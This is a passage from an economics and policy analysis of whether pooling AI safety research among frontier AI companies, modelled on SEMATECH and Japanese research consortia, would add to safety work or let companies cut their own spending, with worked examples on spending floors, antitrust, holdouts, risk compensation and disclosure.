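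Lach estimates that an extra dollar of subsidy led firms to spend 41 cents more of their own money in the long run. If firms changed nothing else, each grant dollar would raise their own spending by a dollar when it funded a project that would not otherwise have happened, and cut it by a dollar when it funded one they would have done anyway. On that assumption, a 41-cent increase would mean that about 70% of the money went to the first kind of project and 30% to the second. Lach adds that firms also closed or slowed other projects after winning a grant, partly because skilled researchers were scarce.

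Results elsewhere vary. Lach cites American evidence that some young technology firms cut their research after winning federal grants, and Spanish evidence that public money fully displaced private money at about 30% of firms. A Norwegian study found little displacement. So a subsidy can raise or lower a firm's own spending even when the firm isn't cooperating with others.

Sakakibara found that in the Japanese consortia, doubling the subsidy per firm lowered members' research spending by 3.6%. An average subsidy lowered it by about 11% compared with no subsidy (the figure in the earlier table). Without a subsidy, the average consortium would have raised spending by about 24% instead of 13%.

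The split between the effect of joining and the effect of the subsidy is less reliable than their total, because it depends on the unit used to measure the subsidy. Sakakibara used the logarithm of one plus the subsidy in millions of yen. If the subsidy had been in thousands of yen, the estimated fall due to the subsidy would have been much larger and the fall due to joining correspondingly smaller, but the total for a typical subsidised consortium would have changed little.

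Japanese subsidies also influenced which firms joined consortia. From 1961, Japan gave tax benefits to research associations and greatly reduced its grants to individual companies. Firms that wanted substantial public money for research therefore had to form a consortium. Those already planning to expand their research had the most to gain, and their later spending would make consortia appear to raise research spending more than they did.

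Unlike recipients of the Israeli grants, SEMATECH's members did not have to start new projects in their own laboratories to benefit from the subsidy. Lach's estimate is therefore no reason to expect that SEMATECH's federal money raised members' own research spending. Sakakibara's estimate is closer to SEMATECH's case and suggests a small reduction.

### The studies compared

None of the data on cooperation below is more recent than 1995. Branstetter and Sakakibara also studied American consortia under the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program, but they measured research productivity instead of spending, so their results can't show whether SEMATECH was typical of American consortia.

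| Study | Firms | Direction | Size of effect on spending | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branstetter and Sakakibara | Japanese firms with 195 consortia between them, 1983–89 | Up, or no change | +1.4% to +1.9% per consortium, but +0.1% with firm fixed effects | The increase comes mainly from differences between firms |
| Sakakibara | 267 Japanese firms, 1969–94 | Up on average, down among similar firms | +10% to +13% for an average consortium; −34% for a single industry before any subsidy effect | Firms may have joined because they were already changing their research plans |
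| Kaiser | 1,223 German service firms, 1995 survey | Probably up | +18%, with a 95% interval of −10% to +47% | Too few cooperating firms for a precise estimate |
| Becker and Dietz | 2,048 German manufacturers, 1992 | Up | Positive at the 1% significance level | One year of data and a doubtful correction for who cooperates |

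## What the evidence implies for pooled AI safety research

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law calls for a "SEMATECH for AI" in *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, published in The Fulcrum. It would reduce duplicate work at AI companies, universities and non-profits, and pay for research that the market undersupplies, such as new kinds of AI and better tests of what AI models can do. Frazier wants it to be narrow and temporary, to depend on real private money and to share its results widely.

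Cutting duplicate work would lower members' spending, as the sharing hypothesis predicts, while funding neglected research would raise it. Frazier, whose figures mostly concern savings, puts SEMATECH's return at $1.40 to $2.80, apparently for each dollar invested. In Irwin and Klenow's model, members can save $1.40 on their own research for each dollar SEMATECH spends, and $2.80 for each dollar they pay in dues. A return made up of such savings does not include any new knowledge.

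Frazier's proposal covers AI research in general. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, deals with safety research, which aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Felstead suggests that companies could pool computing power for safety work, exchange methods and test each other's models, and lists less duplicated work as one of the benefits. SEMATECH's members probably kept some of the money they saved by duplicating less work. Whether pooling would make AI safer therefore depends partly on what AI companies did with their savings.

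### What AI companies pool now

AI companies pool very little research money. Their main joint fund is the AI Safety Fund, set up in October 2023 and now run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the fund's size as just over $10 million, while its *Annual Report* for 2024–25 gives $12 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists. A first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second, in November 2025, gave $5.2 million to 11.

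The grants pay outside researchers, not joint teams from the companies. For example, the biosecurity group SecureBio developed a 322-question test on practical problems in virus research. Every company's safety team can use it to check whether an AI model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work. The test resembles SEMATECH's standard procedure for testing new machines, which saved each chipmaker from writing its own.

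The fund is too small at present to have much effect on company budgets. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At SEMATECH's basic rate of 1% of sales, Anthropic would owe $168 million for that quarter, 14 times the whole fund. SEMATECH capped dues at $15 million a year, but even that is more than the fund has raised from all its donors since 2023.

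The Forum also runs an information-sharing agreement, which its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in March 2025. They tell each other about weaknesses in their models, such as ways around the safeguards, about threats such as attempts to steal a model, and about dangerous capabilities. They don't plan or pay for research together under it. The agreement could still prevent some duplication, since SEMATECH's members learned a good deal just by discussing their problems. But Felstead notes that few details of how it works are public. Most items in the Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, are briefs and reports on good practice. The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in fiscal 2025, while SEMATECH's early budget was about $200 million a year.

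OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to joint research in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attention from regulators.

In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the body's planned work as setting standards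 for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. SEMATECH did some work of this kind too, but it also had a joint research budget, which the reported plan doesn't include.

### Savings or safety

A made-up example shows how the same pool could lead to more safety research or less. Five AI companies each spend 100 on safety research, then each pay 10 into a new pool that gets no government subsidy. The usefulness parameter, θ, is 0.5, so each unit the pool spends replaces half a unit of research at every company. The pool spends 50, which gives each company the equivalent of 25 of its own research.

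| What each company does | Own research | Dues | Total spending | Effective R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pool | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Keeps effective R&D at 100 | 75 | 10 | 85 | 100 |
| Keeps total spending at 100 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 115 |
| Keeps own research at 100 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 125 |

Effective R&D here means the safety knowledge a company can use. If each company keeps its effective R&D at 100, the pool saves each of them 15 and adds nothing to safety. If each company keeps its total spending at 100, each has 15% more safety knowledge than before.

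Irwin and Klenow's equation for effective R&D predicts that companies will save 15 and learn nothing extra. The outcome could differ if a company has a fixed safety budget, as some SEMATECH members seem to have had for research, or if something obliges it to keep spending.

The pool also has to repay its cost. Each company pays 10 and receives 50θ, so it loses if θ is below 0.2. At a θ of 0.1, close to Irwin and Klenow's original estimate for SEMATECH, each company gets back only 5, so its effective R&D falls to 95 if it keeps its total spending at 100. SEMATECH could break even at a lower θ because it had 14 members and a subsidy.

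If a government matched the dues, the pool would double to 100 and give each company the equivalent of 50. Companies that wanted to keep effective R&D at 100 would then cut their own research to 50 and their total spending to 60. The government would spend 50 and the five companies together would spend 125 less than with an unsubsidised pool, but the subsidy would not add to what any of them knew about safety.

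Companies could easily put their savings to other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal use. Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to spend on making its models more capable. Mowshowitz interprets the documents for its share offering to mean that its core plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

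Gan's model helps estimate this harm. It describes an AI company that starts with 50% of its compute in research on more capable models, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers, and that reaches a very advanced level of AI in 18 months. Suppose the pool lets the company cut its safety work by 15%, as in the example, and the company moves the freed compute to capability research. The share for capability research rises from 50% to 50.75%, and by Gan's formulas the company reaches the advanced level only two or three days sooner. The greater harm is the loss of the safety research that the freed compute could have supported.

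### A floor on each company's own spending

Minimum dues were enough to make SEMATECH's members share the cost of the consortium. Minimum dues wouldn't ensure that an AI safety pool added to safety, because companies that save 15 pay the same dues as those that save nothing. The five companies would also need a minimum for their own research. A minimum of 90 would keep their total spending at 100 and raise their effective R&D to 115.

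Several proposals would set minimums for safety work, though not as part of a pool. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling very advanced AI. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that a minimum share of compute go to safety research that others can inspect.

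Writing a floor on members' own research into a research venture's agreement could create a legal problem. Felstead argues that well-drafted safety collaborations could count as joint ventures under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, as amended. But the Act doesn't protect agreements that require members to do other research, so it wouldn't cover the floor. The floor wouldn't automatically be illegal, since it would increase research instead of limiting it.

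AI companies could avoid the antitrust problem if each publicly promised its own spending floor without an agreement, or if the government required one. Felstead makes the same distinction for pauses in AI development. A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement with its rivals, and companies that pause because the law requires it don't break antitrust law. A company could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

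How much antitrust law limits cooperation on safety is disputed. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety, while Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what they allow. In 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The exemption would help companies warn each other, but it wouldn't cover an agreement on research budgets.

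A floor is also easy to evade. Gan points out that it is hard to tell safety research from capability research, and that legitimate safety work can make models more capable. A company that had cut its own safety research from 100 units to 75 could meet a floor of 90 by relabelling 15 units of capability research as safety research.

### Whether shared methods replace companies' own work

The five-company example assumes that pooled research substitutes for research at each company. Much safety work has to happen at the company that built the model, however, and some of it becomes worthwhile only because of what others have shared. Felstead's forms of cooperation could have either effect:

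| What companies share | Own work it could replace | Own work it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Writing a similar test | Running the test and fixing what it reveals |
| Reports of incidents | Finding the same fault independently | Checking their own models for the fault |
| Safety methods | Developing a similar method | Adapting the method to their own models |
| Compute | Paying for their own test runs | Tests that a smaller company could not otherwise afford |

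SecureBio's 322-question virology test can lower one company's spending and raise another's. A company that would have written its own test saves that cost. A company that had no plans for one can now learn cheaply that its model gives dangerous advice, and may then have to spend a good deal on safeguards.

A pool for AI safety might have a higher θ than SEMATECH did. Companies can copy software and test questions almost for free, whereas SEMATECH's members sent engineers to Austin for months to learn its methods. But outside researchers often cannot use a company's unreleased models, so their results may not apply well to those models. Nobody has estimated θ for safety research, and the value of 0.5 in the example is an assumption.

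Evidence from other consortia is mixed, but it suggests that the similarity of AI companies would encourage them to spend less on their own research. In Sakakibara's Japanese data, members with similar businesses tended to cut their research, while members from different fields spent more to learn from each other. The large AI companies train similar models by similar methods. A company also needs its own safety researchers to make use of other people's results, which is another reason to set a minimum for each member's own research.

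Rivalry would limit what the companies shared. For example, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If safety research also reveals how to build better models, companies have the same reason to withhold it that chipmakers had to withhold their process settings.

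SEMATECH's members were reluctant to share some kinds of research, so it moved to research on equipment, which they could share more easily. An AI safety consortium would probably concentrate on tests and standards for the same reason. These are useful, but a company that joined for help controlling its most advanced models might be as disappointed as the chipmakers that left SEMATECH.

### Duplication as an independent check

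If two chipmakers test the same machine and get the same result, the second test may add little, but a repeated test can be valuable in safety research. Felstead recommends that companies test each other's models partly because each company has its own blind spots.

Suppose two teams each miss 30% of a model's dangerous behaviours. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 9%. A pool that replaces both teams with one saves half the money but raises the share missed from 9% to 30%. The second team is less valuable if both teams use the same methods. If half of each team's misses are behaviours that no current method can detect, they still miss about 18% together.

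Effective R&D, as economists usually measure it, counts a repeated experiment as adding nothing, so it misses the value of checking results. In the five-company example, companies that cut their own research to 75 keep the same effective R&D, but they may also have stopped checking each other's results, which would make their knowledge less reliable.

Sharing methods also exposes every company to the same mistakes. If all five companies rely on one test and it misses a dangerous ability, all five may release models with that ability. Arrow's case for trying many approaches early on applies here, because many areas of AI safety research are still at an early stage.

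Companies can reduce this risk by sharing the materials for a test but having separate teams run it and judge the results. A second judgement is useful when evidence is ambiguous, as it was in METR's work at Anthropic. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the report had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Having one team interpret such evidence would save money but make errors harder to notice.

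### Private gains and public money

SEMATECH's members gained directly from better manufacturing, but the benefits of AI safety go largely to the public. Felstead quotes Amanda Askell and colleagues, who in 2019 described a race to cut corners on safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each believes it is better off not cooperating.

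Companies have some private reasons to invest in safety. Customers may avoid an unreliable model, and an accident could bring lawsuits or costly regulation. Some companies also have goals beyond profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' interests against those of other people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much the company would pay for safety.

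The weaker these private reasons are, the less safety research companies do on their own, and the less a pool can replace. This makes the commitment hypothesis more plausible for AI safety than for much of SEMATECH's work. If the pool in the five-company example paid only for projects that no company would have done on its own, the companies would have no matching research to cut. Each company's total spending would rise to 110, and all the pool's results would be new knowledge.

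Careful choice of projects could therefore partly replace a minimum on members' own research spending. Frazier's plan includes a version of this, since it would fund research that the market undersupplies. But that aim conflicts with the plan's other aim of reducing duplicate work, because a pool saves members most when it does what they are already doing. A pool meant to increase safety should prioritize neglected work, even though it would then save its members less.

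Public money is easier to justify for pooled AI safety research than it was for SEMATECH, provided it pays for neglected work. SEMATECH's members mostly kept paying after the subsidy ended, but companies earn no revenue from safety benefits that go to the public, so they might reasonably decline to fund research that is worth far more than it costs.

### Companies outside the pool

The Forum's six members include most of the leading American AI companies but not Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, or any Chinese developer. SEMATECH's members could gain a competitive advantage when outsiders fell behind. But a company that falls behind on AI safety can harm everyone, including the pool's members, because an escaped or misused model would affect more than its developer's customers.

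The case for a holdback rule like SEMATECH's, which delayed outsiders' access to new machines, is different for a safety pool, because withholding results would leave outsiders' models less safe. But if the pool published everything, companies would have less reason to join.

In the five-company example, suppose that all results are public and one company leaves. The other four pay a combined 40 into the pool, which gives every company the equivalent of 20. The company that left needs 80 of its own research to keep its effective R&D at 100, and it pays no dues. As a member, it would spend 85 including dues, so it saves 5 by leaving. So would any of the others, although all five are better off with the full pool than with none.

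Government matching would remove the incentive to leave in this example, because each company's 10 in dues would add 20 to the pool and return 10 to the company that paid it. The companies would stay in the pool, but without a required minimum for their own research spending, they would still use the pool's results to cut their budgets.

Some material is too dangerous to publish, such as detailed questions about making biological weapons. The Forum has proposed making some information about biological safety tests public, sharing some only with trusted experts and keeping the rest private. SEMATECH restricted access to protect its members' advantage, whereas a safety pool could restrict only the material that would be dangerous to publish. Outsiders that needed this material to test their models could receive it under the same secrecy rules as members.

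### When better safety knowledge leads to more risk

Even a pool that adds to safety knowledge doesn't necessarily reduce danger. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, which economists call risk compensation. AI developers could respond to better safety methods in a similar way. Gan surveys several models of AI races in which developers can choose to do so. In a model by Jensen and colleagues (2023), developers divide the compute they buy between safety and performance, and in one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), they divide their resources between safety and speed.

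A simple calculation shows how risk could rise. Suppose a company earns 1 for each unit of speed at which it develops AI, and loses 25 if it causes an accident. An accident costs society 100 in total, including the company's loss. The chance of an accident is the company's speed squared, divided by K, the level of safety knowledge. The company's expected gain, its speed minus 25 times the chance of an accident, is highest at a speed of K/50.

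| Situation | Speed | Chance of accident | Company's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 100 | 2 | 4% | 1 | −2 |
| K = 200, speed unchanged | 2 | 2% | 1.5 | 0 |
| K = 200, company chooses its speed | 4 | 8% | 2 | −4 |

Doubling safety knowledge halves the risk at any given speed. But the company then doubles its speed, so the chance of an accident rises from 4% to 8%. This benefits the company even though it leaves society worse off, because the company bears only a quarter of the damage.

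The result depends on how much the company gains by going faster. If each doubling of speed added only a fixed amount to its earnings, the company would speed up just enough to leave the risk unchanged. If chip supplies, regulation or an agreement held its speed at 2, the risk would fall to 2%. Shared safety research is therefore more likely to reduce risk when something else limits the pace of development.

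Making companies pay for the harm they cause would help too. If the company in the table lost the full 100 in an accident, it would choose a speed of 0.5 when K is 100 and 1 when K is 200. The risk would still rise with better knowledge, from 0.25% to 0.5%, but society would gain overall, because the company would speed up only when the benefits exceeded the whole cost.

Some safety research also slows companies down by showing that a model is more dangerous than they thought. Suppose a company believes K is 200 and chooses a speed of 4, but K is really 100, so the true risk is 16%. If a test reveals the error, the company cuts its speed to 2 and the risk falls to 4%. Tests of dangerous abilities, which the AI Safety Fund already supports, are more likely to have this effect than methods that make existing models safer to release.

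Gan's results show what safety research could achieve if companies did not speed up in response. The baseline scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Raising the safety share of compute from 5% to 14.8% by taking compute from customers lowers that chance to 57.7%, without changing when the company's capabilities arrive. Using more of the safety compute early lowers the chance further, to about 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces risk from then on.

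Research is more useful when done early, which is a reason not to copy SEMATECH too closely. Most of SEMATECH's projects were not due to finish until four or five years after its founding, whereas the dangerous period in Gan's scenario lasts 18 months. A pool that spent its first two years on buildings and negotiations could miss that period entirely. The AI Safety Fund announced its first grants about six months after it began, but its second round came more than a year and a half later.

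### What the companies would have to disclose

The dispute about SEMATECH lasted because researchers lacked the chip research accounts of eight founding members. An AI safety pool would have the same problem unless companies recorded their safety spending separately before the pool began. The accounts would need to distinguish in-house research, dues to the pool and grants to outsiders, and all members would need to define safety research the same way.

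Current disclosures fall well short of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers show the public how they divide their compute. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is a useful start, but compute leaves out salaries and other costs, and a single week can't show a trend.

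A share can also mislead, as R&D intensity did for chipmakers. If a company doubled its research compute while the safety share fell from 6% to 4%, its safety compute would still rise by a third. Companies would need to report amounts as well as shares.

Anthropic's share-offering documents make more of its finances public, but safety spending is not among the figures that have attracted attention. Mowshowitz's ten main points from the filing cover the company's cash, its profits and roughly $800 billion of compute commitments, but include no figure for safety. Gan uses one AI company's 2026 accounts to show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers, but assumes a safety share of 5% for the model. Investors can therefore see a company's compute spending far more easily than the share of it that goes to safety.

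Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data, and they could check its figures without publishing its secrets. Other members of a pool would need similar checks, since any of them could meet a spending target by relabelling other research as safety research.

Good accounts alone would not show what companies would have spent without the pool. With only six members, a regression like Irwin and Klenow's would be even less reliable than it was for SEMATECH. Before the pool started, companies could instead give their safety research plans to outside auditors, who could later compare them with what the companies did. Companies might exaggerate their plans, so the pool could also choose some of its projects at random.

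Suppose the members agree on 20 equally promising research topics, and the pool, which can afford only ten, picks them at random. Auditors then record how much each member spends on all 20. If members cut their own spending on the chosen topics but not on the others, the pool is replacing their research. If they spend more of their own money on the chosen topics, the pool is making more research worthwhile. Members might move money from the chosen topics to the rest, which would exaggerate the difference between the two sets of topics, so the auditors would also need to track each member's total research spending.
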